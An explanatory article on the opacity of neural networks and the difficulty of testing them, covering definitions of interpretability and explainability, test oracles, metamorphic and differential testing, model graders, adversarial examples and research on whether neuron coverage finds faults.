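# Why neural networks are hard to test, and what confidence explainability and interpretability can give

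## What it means for a neural network to be a black box to its makers

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, determine what the network computes. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets the weights. It adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the outputs its developers want. Deep neural networks, which have many layers of arithmetic between input and output, are now central to chatbots, the reading of medical images and the prediction of protein structures.

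A system is a black box to people who can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand why it produces a particular output. Most machines are black boxes only to outsiders, but neural networks are black boxes to their makers too. The makers can print out every weight and follow every multiplication, and still not know why the network classified one scan as healthy and the next as diseased. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that computer scientists themselves have trouble explaining why an AI application gives a particular output, or why some models do so well on new data.

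Neural networks are hard to test, and it is also hard to judge whether someone else has tested them well. Testers of ordinary software work from a description of what the software should do, and often from its code as well. A neural network may have no such description, and its weights are a poor substitute for code. Discussions of what might help focus mainly on interpretability and explainability. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what a network computes and why it gives a particular output. Explainability has several competing definitions, one of which also covers how the network came to be.

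### How training produces the weights

Developers make important decisions about a neural network. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, lists the architecture (what kind of system it is and which numbers in it can change), the learning algorithm, and the environment or data from which the system learns. Developers also choose an objective, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. But they do not usually choose the final values of the weights, so they do not fully decide how the network solves its problem.

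One step of training shows why. Suppose that for a certain example the network should output 1, and with its present weights it outputs 0.4. A common objective is the squared error, L = (y − t)², where y is the output and t the target; here L = (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The training software works out, for each weight w, how fast L would change if w changed a little. This rate is the gradient, ∂L/∂w. The software then moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the error:

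w(new) = w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, a weight of 0.7 that multiplies an intermediate value of 0.5 just before the output has a gradient of 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.6, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.76. The software updates every other weight in the same way, moves on to further examples, and repeats the process until the error stops falling or the developers stop it.

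Each of these changes has an exact cause, which is always that slightly raising or lowering the number would reduce the error on some examples. Nothing in the calculation refers to tumours, grammar or creditworthiness. A large language model, the type of network behind a chatbot, is first trained to predict the next fragment of text, and no one writes the rules it later uses to form a plural or add two numbers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

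A neural network's size also makes it a black box to its makers. A typical machine learning model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024). Nobody can follow that many weights as they change during training, and the finished model is no easier to inspect.

Developers choose a method that limits their influence over the solution because training, as Zednik points out, often finds subtle and unintuitive solutions that more traditional programming would probably miss. For example, a team that could write down the rules for recognising a tumour would have little need to train a network to do it.

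### A program and a network that do the same job

Consider a vault with two keys that the staff must turn together. An alarm should sound if only one key turns. In the programming language Python the rule takes five lines:

```
def alarm(key_a, key_b):
    one_key_only = (key_a != key_b)
    if one_key_only:
        return 1
    return 0
```

A very small neural network can do the same job. Let a and b be 1 for a turned key and 0 for an unturned one. The network computes two intermediate values (its "hidden units") and then an output y, and the alarm sounds if y is above 0.5:

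h₁ = max(0, 1.7a − 1.6b − 0.1)
h₂ = max(0, −0.9a + 1.2b − 0.2)
y = 0.6h₁ + 1.1h₂ + 0.05

Training might produce nine weights like these. A reader can see all of them, and can also see all of the program. But the reason for an alarm is written in the program's second line, which checks whether the keys differ. Names in code can mislead, though here anyone can check the name against the comparison next to it. The 1.7 and the −0.9 have no such label, so a reader has to work out why the alarm sounds, which is possible with nine numbers. The first hidden unit is clearly above zero when key A has turned and key B has not, and the second when B has turned and A has not, so the network in effect compares the keys.

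A second network of the same shape reaches the same answers by another route:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

This network counts the turned keys and cancels the count when it reaches two. It agrees with the first network and the program on all four combinations of turned and unturned keys, but they no longer agree if both keys stop halfway, with a and b each at 0.5.

| Key A | Key B | Program | First network's y | Second network's y |
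|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |

Someone reading the program could have predicted its answer in the last row, but someone with either network would have had to do the sum or first reconstruct the method behind the weights. When there are millions of weights, a computer can still do the sum for a given input, but a reader with pencil and paper cannot reconstruct the method. Zednik gives two reasons for this. The weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on many others. Many networks also represent abstract features of their data in patterns that do not correspond to individual weights, and in that case a person who knew every weight would still have the wrong kind of knowledge. Researchers have built methods for finding such patterns, with mixed success.

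### Lack of access and lack of comprehension

People call a system a black box for two different reasons. A company that pays to use a model over the internet sends in text and gets text back, but can't examine the weights because the supplier keeps them. The supplier's own engineers can examine the weights, but they don't understand what the weights amount to.

The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* names each condition separately. In a "closed box", a program can obtain only the system's outputs. An "opaque box" lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that it does not hold its criteria and its way of deciding in an intelligible form. According to a note in the draft, access alone does not make a system interpretable, and a structure of millions of parameters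 is not usually intelligible. The draft also allows "black box" as a synonym for both terms, which matches common usage and partly explains why people misunderstand each other.

Either condition can occur without the other. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, is a standard example of a system that is secret but not too complex to understand. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, take the example from the computer scientist Rudin. The program is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine it, but its documentation suggests that they could understand it if they did. A large network whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download is not secret, but it is still too complex to understand. Both conditions apply to customers of a commercial chatbot.

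A court order, a contract or a decision to publish can quickly give outsiders access to a model that its developer has kept secret, but it doesn't explain a model that is opaque even to its developer. A regulator who demands and receives the weights of a large model will have roughly the same difficulty understanding it as the developer does.

### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers of science had met this problem in computer simulations before neural networks became common. Most of them start from Paul Humphreys's definition, which Zednik quotes, as do Buijsman and Durán. Under this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t exactly when X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t.

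On this definition, opacity is a person's lack of knowledge about a process, not a physical property of it. The same network can therefore be opaque to one engineer and less so to another, or opaque this year and not next. Opacity also depends on which elements of the process are relevant. Zednik suggests that these are the ones a person could cite to explain some later step or the final output. He uses a system that scores loan applicants to show how they vary from person to person. A bank teller who enters the data needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on. An engineer who maintains the system needs to identify whatever lies between input and output and be able to intervene on it. An examiner needs to establish whether the system complies with rules on privacy, discrimination or fraud. Knowing all the weights would not help any of the three very much.

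Humphreys also has a stricter notion, essential opacity, for cases where the person could not come to know the relevant elements. This is a practical limit that depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce the number of essentially opaque systems.

Burrell, whose scheme Doboszewski and Elder summarise, instead classifies opacity by its source: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, or the scale and complexity of the system. Secrecy produces the closed box. Technical illiteracy is the observer's lack of training, which teaching can fix. Only scale and complexity make a system opaque to its makers as well as everyone else, and they produce the black box that worries testers of neural networks.

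Creel, whose account Doboszewski and Elder also report, distinguishes three things a person might know: how the algorithm functions as a whole, how the code realises it, and how the program actually ran, including the hardware and the input data. For the vault alarm, these are whether the network compares keys or counts them, how the software carries out the sums, and which machine ran it on which readings. Creel argues that any attempt to reduce opacity has to consider all three. The makers of a large network usually know the code well and can log the run, but they lack knowledge of how the network functions as a whole. A tester given excellent code documentation and complete logs can easily miss this gap.

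According to Doboszewski and Elder, Boge distinguishes between opacity about how a neural network learns and opacity about what it learns. In the vault example, the first question is why training ended at weights that compare the keys rather than weights that count them. The second is whether the finished network compares or counts. A person can answer one without answering the other. Physicists, for instance, can test whether a network relies on a particle's mass by removing the information about mass from its data and seeing whether its performance drops. They don't need a record of how the weights changed during training. The second question is normally more urgent for a tester, because the network's response to the half-turned keys depends only on what it learned.

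Søgaard draws a related distinction between not knowing why a network gives output y for input x and not knowing why training on particular data produced the weights it did. Even perfect records of training can leave the second question open.

Other computer models can be opaque to their makers. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Winsberg's point that developers of climate models do not always fully understand which features account for a model's successes and failures. They argue that scientists can sometimes establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, but this claim is still disputed.

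### Black-box and white-box testing

Software testers have long used "black box" in another sense, to describe a way of testing rather than a gap in anyone's knowledge. Testing is one part of quality assurance, which Felderer and Ramler (2021), in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, define as the systematic examination of how far a product can satisfy stated and implied needs. Testers cannot try every input to even a moderately complex system, so they need a principle for choosing some. In black-box testing they base the choice on a specification of what the system must do, written independently of the system, while in white-box testing they base it on the system's internal structure. Felderer and Ramler add a third group of techniques based on the tester's experience.

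White-box testing of the five-line alarm program is easy. The program can end in two ways, so the tester picks one input for each, such as turning both keys and then turning key A alone. The program's branches are a good guide to which inputs to test because a programmer wrote each one to handle a case that mattered.

Anyone with a network's weights can do the same in a mechanical sense. Researchers have proposed measures of neuron coverage, which record how much of a network's internal structure a set of tests has activated, and tools that generate inputs to increase that coverage. But high coverage can leave important cases untested. In the second vault network, turning both keys gives hidden unit values of 2 and 1, both above zero, and the correct output of 0. This single test activates every unit and passes, without trying any case in which the alarm should sound. The units do not stand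 for cases that anybody had in mind, so activating them all does not check all the cases. To choose useful inputs by structure, the tester would have to know what the parts of the structure do, and that knowledge is missing. Felderer and Ramler therefore count the choice of representative inputs as an open problem, despite the coverage measures.

The weights are still useful to a tester, who can use them to calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most. This helps the tester search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with a change that a person would barely notice but that makes the network severely misclassify them. Felderer and Ramler call these a new type of bug that conventional software does not have. This search can find failures efficiently, but the tester still won't know which others remain.

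Black-box testing is routine in the software industry and needs no view of the inside of a system. Felderer and Ramler ask why the opacity of neural networks should then trouble testers, and answer that the problem lies with the specification. In conventional development, people know the rules first and build the system to follow them. In machine learning, developers supply examples, and training looks for rules that connect inputs to outputs. A tester of the finished network may therefore have neither a written rule to test against nor a readable one inside the system. Opacity also makes it harder to find out what went wrong after a test fails.

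### Explainability as interpretability plus a known genesis

Suppose a hospital is about to buy a neural network that reads chest scans. Its staff may want to know why the network marked a particular scan as suspicious. They may also want to know who trained it, on whose scans, with what objective and software, and whether anyone has changed it since. On one account of explainability, both kinds of question matter. A system is explainable to the extent that people can understand why it produced a given output (its interpretability) and have justified confidence about where it came from and whether it was made properly (its genesis).

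How a model computes its outputs and how it was developed are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. Suppose a bank scores applicants with a short formula that gives points for income and for years at the same address. The formula is highly interpretable, because an auditor can work out exactly how it produced each score. But the auditor would need records from outside the formula to learn that the bank had fitted it only to customers it had already accepted, or that an employee had changed one of the numbers after the risk committee approved it.

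The makers of the scan reader might keep everything that went into training it: the scans with their sources and labels, the code, the settings, and the random numbers with which training began. An independent laboratory could then repeat the training and get exactly the same weights. There would be little doubt about what the network is or how it arose, but the laboratory still couldn't tell a radiologist why the network marked a particular scan. Repeating the training would only produce another copy of the same unexplained network. Records of data and training can suggest where to look. They might show, for instance, that most of the diseased scans came from one machine, but someone would still have to find out whether the network uses that pattern.

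"Why does it do that?" can be a question about a system's history as well as its mechanism, and a person deciding whether to rely on the system has reason to ask both. This supports treating confidence in where a system came from as a form of explainability. The objection that such confidence isn't an explanation, and that the label stretches the word, has some force as a point about language.

*Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey by Gilpin and colleagues, also starts from the view that interpretability is insufficient on its own. It defines explainable models as those that can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust, or give insight into the causes of decisions. These are all things the system can offer its users, and none of them requires anyone to know how developers made it. Including trust also weakens the definition for testing purposes, because a fluent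 but mistaken summary can gain trust just as a correct one can.

One position in the debate over medical AI holds that neural networks are already explainable. An output follows from the input and the weights, and its derivation, however long, is an explanation in the ordinary sense used in philosophy of science. For the vault alarm with only key A turned, the derivation is the sum that ends in 1.01. On this view, people still lack the interpretation they want, which is a version of the explanation that they can follow. Separating explanation from human understanding in this way shows that more arithmetic will not satisfy someone who asks for reasons, but it does little for a tester, who already had the derivation.

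The standards bodies tie explainability more closely to its human audience. The final text of ISO/IEC's specification, from September 2025, defines it as a property of an AI system that lets a particular group of people comprehend why the system behaves as it does. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the field's terms are inconsistent, and they use "explainability" to cover methods that others classify as interpretability. Their definition in effect covers the first half of the two-part account and omits genesis.

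The draft of March 2025 distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. An explanation may express either. Under this wording, a supplier could explain why a scan was marked as suspicious by giving a medically sound case that had nothing to do with the network's computation. That explanation would not give a tester the rationale, which is needed to predict the next output.

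The ISO/IEC draft covers much of what the two-part account calls genesis under the heading of transparency. It considers a system transparent when the relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about it, such as data sources, labelling protocols, and design choices and assumptions. But transparency in this sense concerns communication, and a supplier who misremembered half of the training data could still give the hospital a full and orderly description of it. To have justified confidence in the genesis of the scan reader, the hospital would also need a way to check that description against the training that took place.

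## Defining a correct answer and choosing what to test

Testers can judge ordinary software without looking inside it because they have a specification. Testers of a payroll program, for example, use the rules on pay and tax to choose inputs, such as a week just over the overtime limit, and to work out what the payslip should show. Felderer and Ramler observe that a neural network usually lacks a specification.

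Someone testing a network that marks suspicious chest scans can still give it a scan and read the output. But they have no document they can use to work out which scans are most worth trying or what the right answer is for each.

Many ordinary programs also have poor specifications, but their testers can read the code or ask the programmer to find out which cases the program distinguishes. A neural network's opacity matters because it removes this option. It matters much less when a correct output is easy to recognise. If a network sorts names alphabetically, a tester only has to check that every name is still there and that the names are in order. Reading scans, translating and driving have no such simple check.

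Developers can write partial specifications for these tasks. A hospital might require the scan reader to reject images that are not chest scans and to answer within five seconds. Testers can check both requirements with ordinary tests, but neither defines a medically correct reading.

### Why a labelled dataset is not a specification

Machine learning teams usually define correct answers with a labelled dataset, a collection of inputs that people have paired with the right outputs. They train the network on most of it, hold back the rest, and report the percentage of held-back examples that the network gets right. Machine learning researchers call this testing, but Felderer and Ramler note that software engineers use the word to mean running a system to reveal its defects.

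A rule that overtime begins after 40 hours covers a week of 63.5 hours even if nobody has ever worked one. Ten thousand labelled scans, by contrast, give the right answers only for those scans. Applying them to a new patient requires assuming that the new scan is similar to the labelled ones.

The held-back examples also tend to have the same gaps as the training examples, because both come from the same source. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits. It read 99% of held-back upright digits correctly. When the researchers rotated the images, its accuracy fell to 95% at 15 degrees, 44% at 45 degrees and 17% at 90 degrees. Testing only on upright digits would not have revealed this drop. A specification is also needed to define whether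 the network should read a digit lying on its side, because that can't be determined from the upright images.

Labels can be wrong in the same way throughout a dataset. If the hospital radiologists who label the scans regularly overlook a certain kind of small tumour, a network that also overlooks it will be scored as correct on those tumours.

A percentage score also changes what counts as a failure. Software engineers normally treat any wrong output as a defect to fix. Felderer and Ramler point out that a system with 99% accuracy will fail about once in a hundred runs, and that its developers accept this. One misread scan therefore doesn't show that the network has missed its promised accuracy. The score also doesn't show which scans the network gets wrong. One network with 99% accuracy might make scattered mistakes on blurred scans, while another misreads every scan from a small group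 of patients. A hospital would need to specify which kinds of error it can accept, as well as how many.

### The oracle problem and human labels

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine whether an output is correct. For the payroll program, it might be the tax rules and a calculator. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Felderer and Ramler expect the problem to get much worse once a system is in use, because people enter unanticipated values and combinations of values for which no one has prepared the right answers.

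Human judgement is the most common oracle for neural networks, but it is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. In some fields, they struggle to answer. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) notes that even security professionals have trouble recognising malware without running it, and that running each file in isolation takes a long time. Later events sometimes provide a better oracle. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious mark on a scan was a tumour, but doctors order one only when they are worried enough.

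Testers who can get only a few inputs labelled have to choose which ones people should look at. One method, DeepGini, picks the inputs on which the network is least certain. It gives each input a score of 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the network assigns to the possible answers. A medical scan with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, and one with 0.99 and 0.01 scores about 0.02, so the radiologist checks the evenly balanced scan first. This finds many errors with few labels when the network tends to be uncertain about the inputs it gets wrong, but it ranks confident mistakes last.

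### Metamorphic testing

A tester who does not know the right output for any single input may still know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. For example, suppose a network scores loan applications from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a safer loan. Nobody can say exactly what score a particular applicant should get, but the bank can reasonably require that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, does not lower the score.

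| Application | Income | Years at address | Existing debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| Changed | 33,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.55 |

The score has fallen by 0.07, so the network has violated the relation. At least one of the two scores must be wrong, although the tester doesn't know which. A computer can generate thousands of such pairs without anyone labelling them. The violation rate is the share of pairs that violate the relation.

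These tests can't detect an error that affects both outputs equally. A network that gave every applicant 0.62 would satisfy the income relation. The relation can also be wrong. The rule that turning an image upside down doesn't change its label holds for a photograph of a cat but fails for a handwritten 6, which becomes a 9.

Automatic changes to images can go wrong on a larger scale. DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer cars, alters road scenes and checks whether the steering angle remains suitable. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that DeepTest and Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original labels. Nobody could work out a steering angle from a white image, so a "failure" on one is not evidence of a fault in the network.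 Someone still has to check that the relation holds for the inputs the tool generates.

### Models that judge other models

Pei and colleagues used several networks as oracles for one another. If one driving network turns left at a bend and two others turn right, at least one is likely to be wrong. This is differential testing, which software engineers had already used to compare programs written for the same job. It needs at least two networks and cannot expose a mistake they all make. Networks trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and a majority vote would then label the wrong answer as correct.

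Language models need a different way of judging answers, because a question can have many good answers in different words. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers testing generative models often resort to task-specific measures. One such measure, BLEU, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer, so it can give a low score to a correct answer that is worded differently. Developers therefore often use a second language model to grade the answers against a written list of criteria.

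A model grader is cheap to run and can assess meaning as well as wording, but it is another neural network, so its judgements need an oracle too. It may give higher scores to longer answers, or to whichever of two answers comes first. Evidence from image testing also suggests caution about unusual cases. Guo and colleagues describe a study by Riccio and colleagues that compared automated and human judgements of whether generated test images were valid. The two generally matched, but the automated judgements were less reliable on complex datasets and on valid but atypical images, and testers particularly want to try atypical inputs.

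A grader can agree with people on most answers and still give a failure rate that is far off. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the grader fails 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the good ones. It then fails 16 wrong answers and 49 good ones. It grades 947 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but the measured failure rate is 6.5% when the true rate is 2%, and only about a quarter of the answers it fails are actually wrong.

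Testers can correct for this by having people label a random sample of the answers. From the sample they estimate the share of wrong answers the grader catches, c, and the share of good answers it fails, f. If the grader reports a failure rate r, then

true failure rate = (r − f) / (c − f)

In the example, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.02. The correction assumes that c and f stay the same. A new version of the chatbot that makes subtler mistakes would lower c, and the tester would need fresh human labels to detect the change.

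### Why similar inputs can get different answers

Even with a perfect oracle, testers would have to decide which inputs to try. In ordinary software, they divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each. The payroll program handles weeks of 38 and 39 hours with the same lines of code, so a test of one is strong evidence about the other. Testers concentrate on the boundary at 40 hours.

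This reasoning is unsafe for neural networks, as shown by adversarial examples, in which a barely noticeable change to the input makes the network badly wrong. An artificially simple image classifier shows how this can happen. It takes an image of 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If the sum is above zero, it reports a tumour.

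Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the sum by only 0.0001. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every other pixel by the same amount. The effects then add up, and the sum moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which could easily reverse the answer. If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the sum would typically move by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. A tester who tried random noise might see steady outputs and wrongly conclude that all similar images were safe.

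An attacker can handle real networks, which are not simple sums, by recalculating the most damaging direction after each small step. Projected gradient descent, a widely used method, does this while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance ε of its original value. It looks for a change δ, with no part larger than ε in magnitude, that makes the error L(f(x + δ), t) as large as possible, where f is the network, x the original image and t the correct answer. Using the result as a test assumes that a change of size ε does not change the correct answer. This assumption is a metamorphic relation, and it becomes doubtful as ε grows.

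Harmful changes to an input can be visible and accidental. Pei and colleagues found that a driving network correctly turned left on one road image but turned right on a slightly darker version, and would have hit the guardrail. Testing a handful of similar inputs can't rule out such reversals, but for some networks a mathematical proof can rule them out within a set distance of an input.

### Code coverage and traceability

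Software engineers use coverage to find parts of a program that their tests have missed. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests have run, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of each decision that they have tried. Here is a program that calculates a library fine:

```
def fine(days_late):
    amount = 0
    if days_late > 0:
        amount = 5
    return amount
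```

A single test with a book ten days late runs every statement. Full branch coverage also needs a test with a book returned on time, which makes the condition false.

Now suppose the library's rules allow three days' grace, and the programmer forgot to include it. The tests with zero and ten days both pass and together cover every branch, but the program wrongly fines a reader who is one day late. Measuring the existing branches can't reveal this mistake, because the branch for the grace period is missing. A tester would find it by reading the library's rules.

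Aviation standards therefore tie coverage to requirements. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to its requirements. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code did not run, they may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may be unnecessary.

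The most critical aircraft software also needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision by itself. For a vault door that opens only if key A and key B have both turned, three tests are enough: both keys, A alone, and B alone. Comparing the first test with the second shows that key B can change the result by itself, and comparing it with the third shows the same for key A.

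An engineer can trace the line `if days_late > 0` to a rule about late books, but a single weight in a neural network contributes to many outputs and implements no particular requirement. The Python code that runs the network is traceable, but tests cover it far too easily. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly chosen input ran all of the code.

### Neuron coverage

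Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a more demanding measure. A neuron, such as a hidden unit of the vault alarm, counts as activated if its output is above a chosen threshold θ. For a set of tests T,

neuron coverage of T = (number of neurons whose output exceeds θ for at least one input in T) / (total number of neurons)

The formula in the DeepXplore paper uses "for all" inputs where this one uses "at least one", but the paper's text and experiments use "at least one". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

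Ten random inputs gave full code coverage for all 15 networks in the experiments, which included digit readers, driving systems and malware detectors. With θ at 0.75, the same inputs activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and 0.3% in one large image classifier. Pei and colleagues took this as evidence that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of testing much better than code coverage does. Neuron coverage was harder to satisfy in these experiments, but it could still have little to do with faults.

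DeepXplore used neuron coverage to generate tests as well as to score them. It started from an input that several networks put in the same class, such as "car", and changed the input little by little to make one network disagree. At the same time, it tried to activate a neuron n that no earlier test had activated. With three networks, it increased the quantity

F₁(x) + F₂(x) − λ₁F₃(x) + λ₂ · out(n, x)

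Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the probabilities the networks give to the original class, and out(n, x) is the output of the neuron. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the aims.

The tool found thousands of disagreements, but it might have found most of them without neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues tested this on digit images by running the tool without neuron coverage (λ₂ = 0) and then with it (λ₂ = 1). In all three runs, including neuron coverage reduced the number of disagreements, for example from 871 to 776. It also produced images that differed more from the originals, which the researchers valued because many disagreements can have the same cause. But they measured the difference in pixels, which doesn't show that the more varied images exposed more causes.

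### A network with full neuron coverage and an undetected fault

As with the vault alarm, tests can activate every neuron in the following network and still miss important cases. The input x lies between 0 and 10, and the network computes

h₁ = max(0, x − 2)
h₂ = max(0, 5 − x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The specification requires y to be at least 4. A tester tries x = 1 and x = 8, and both pass. With a threshold of 0, these tests achieve 100% neuron coverage. They also switch each neuron on and off, which is more than neuron coverage requires.

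| x | h₁ | h₂ | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Fail |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Fail |
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | Fail |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Pass |

Every input strictly between 1 and 6 fails. Up to x = 2, the output is 5 − x, which drops below 4 as soon as x passes 1. Between 2 and 5, both neurons are on and the output is 3. From 5 upwards, the output is x − 2, which reaches 4 only at x = 6. The network is wrong on half of its input range, so a tester who picked one input at random would have had an even chance of finding the fault.

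The single test x = 3 also gives 100% neuron coverage, and it fails. A set of tests that misses the fault can therefore have the same coverage score as one that finds it.

A stricter measure could require every possible combination of active and inactive neurons. This would require a test between 2 and 5, where both neurons are on, but still not one at 1.5, where the neurons are in the same on-off state as at x = 1. The number of combinations also grows very quickly, since n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns of activation, as Harel-Canada and colleagues note. One of the small digit readers tested with DeepXplore has 268 neurons, which would give about 5 × 10⁸⁰ patterns, though not all of them may be reachable.

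*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proposed four new criteria that adapt MC/DC to neural networks. Tests guided by these criteria found undesired behaviour, but a neuron, unlike a condition in an aircraft program, does not correspond to a requirement.

### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation for the early successes. Coverage measures of this kind divide the possible neuron outputs into many small regions. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions but very few natural inputs. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore tend to increase coverage as it finds failures, even if coverage doesn't help find them.

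They also looked at natural inputs and found no correlation between the number misclassified in a test set and the set's structural coverage, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022). The study was short and preliminary, but it addressed the situation most testers face, in which they have a collection of realistic inputs and want to know whether it is good enough.

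Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They used eight networks for reading digits, recognising objects and steering cars, and generated 2,095 sets of test images with two standard adversarial attacks, starting each set from 100 images. They added a term to the attacks that rewarded more even activation across neurons, and increased its weight in steps to raise neuron coverage. They then checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more successful attacks, more natural images and a better balance of predicted classes.

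Of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Both strong positive correlations came from the same digit-recognition network under the same attack, with values of 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions by changing the threshold, which has no obviously correct value.

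Giving coverage more weight also lowered the attacks' average success rate, from 65% with no weight to 35% with the largest weight. In a separate test, the researchers altered 30 images of each digit to increase coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s, apparently because 8s activate more neurons than most other digits, so changes that led the network to classify an image as an 8 also raised coverage.

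These results are strong evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against using it to judge tests that people have collected, because every failure in the main experiment was adversarial. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. They also point out that studies of ordinary software have found only a weak link between code coverage and how well tests find faults.

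They doubt, however, that neurons are the right thing to count. Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars. Even if one neuron detected vehicles and another detected stop signs, a single picture containing a vehicle and a stop sign would cover both neurons, so the tester could stop without trying a stop sign on an empty road.

### Replies and newer measures

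Cody and colleagues replied that their experiment with rotated digits refuted Li and colleagues' claim about natural inputs. They measured the coverage of combinations of input features, however, rather than of neurons. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and its position on a map of similar images produced by another network. They then looked at pairs of features, such as "a 7" with "very dark". To compare image sets A and B, they calculated

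difference between A and B = (number of pairs found in A but not in B) / (number of pairs found in A)

With the upright images as A and the rotated images as B, the difference rose from 0 to 0.28 as the angle increased and accuracy fell. But a tester would usually want the reverse comparison, which gives the proportion of pairs in the new images that are missing from the training images. That proportion varied between 0.05 and 0.10 with no clear trend, though checking for missing pairs was more useful for sorting individual images. At 45 degrees, the network correctly read 49% of images whose pairs had all appeared among the upright digits, and only 18% of the others. The result supports measuring coverage of features that people have chosen carefully, but it does not contradict Li and colleagues' finding about neurons. The correlation also disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the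 map position, so the usefulness of the measure depends heavily on which features are chosen.

By May 2025, Guo and colleagues had counted 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing. The studies mostly found weak links between the early neuron measures and errors, robustness or fairness. Surprise coverage did better in some of them. It measures how unfamiliar a test input is to the network by comparing the neuron outputs for that input with those for the training data. One study compared test sets of equal size containing different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, while measures based on neuron outputs did not. But surprise coverage was poor at showing whether a test set included many classes of input, and plain neuron coverage was better at this.

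The studies also disagree about whether coverage is the best way to choose which inputs people should label. DeepGini, the uncertainty score, did better overall than coverage measures in one comparison, but a form of surprise coverage beat uncertainty-based scores in another.

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a more elaborate measure called Neural Coverage (NLC), which records how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't a proper coverage measure, because adding a test can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the original two tests are still in the set.

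Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that fails to raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and found that the score could vary by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

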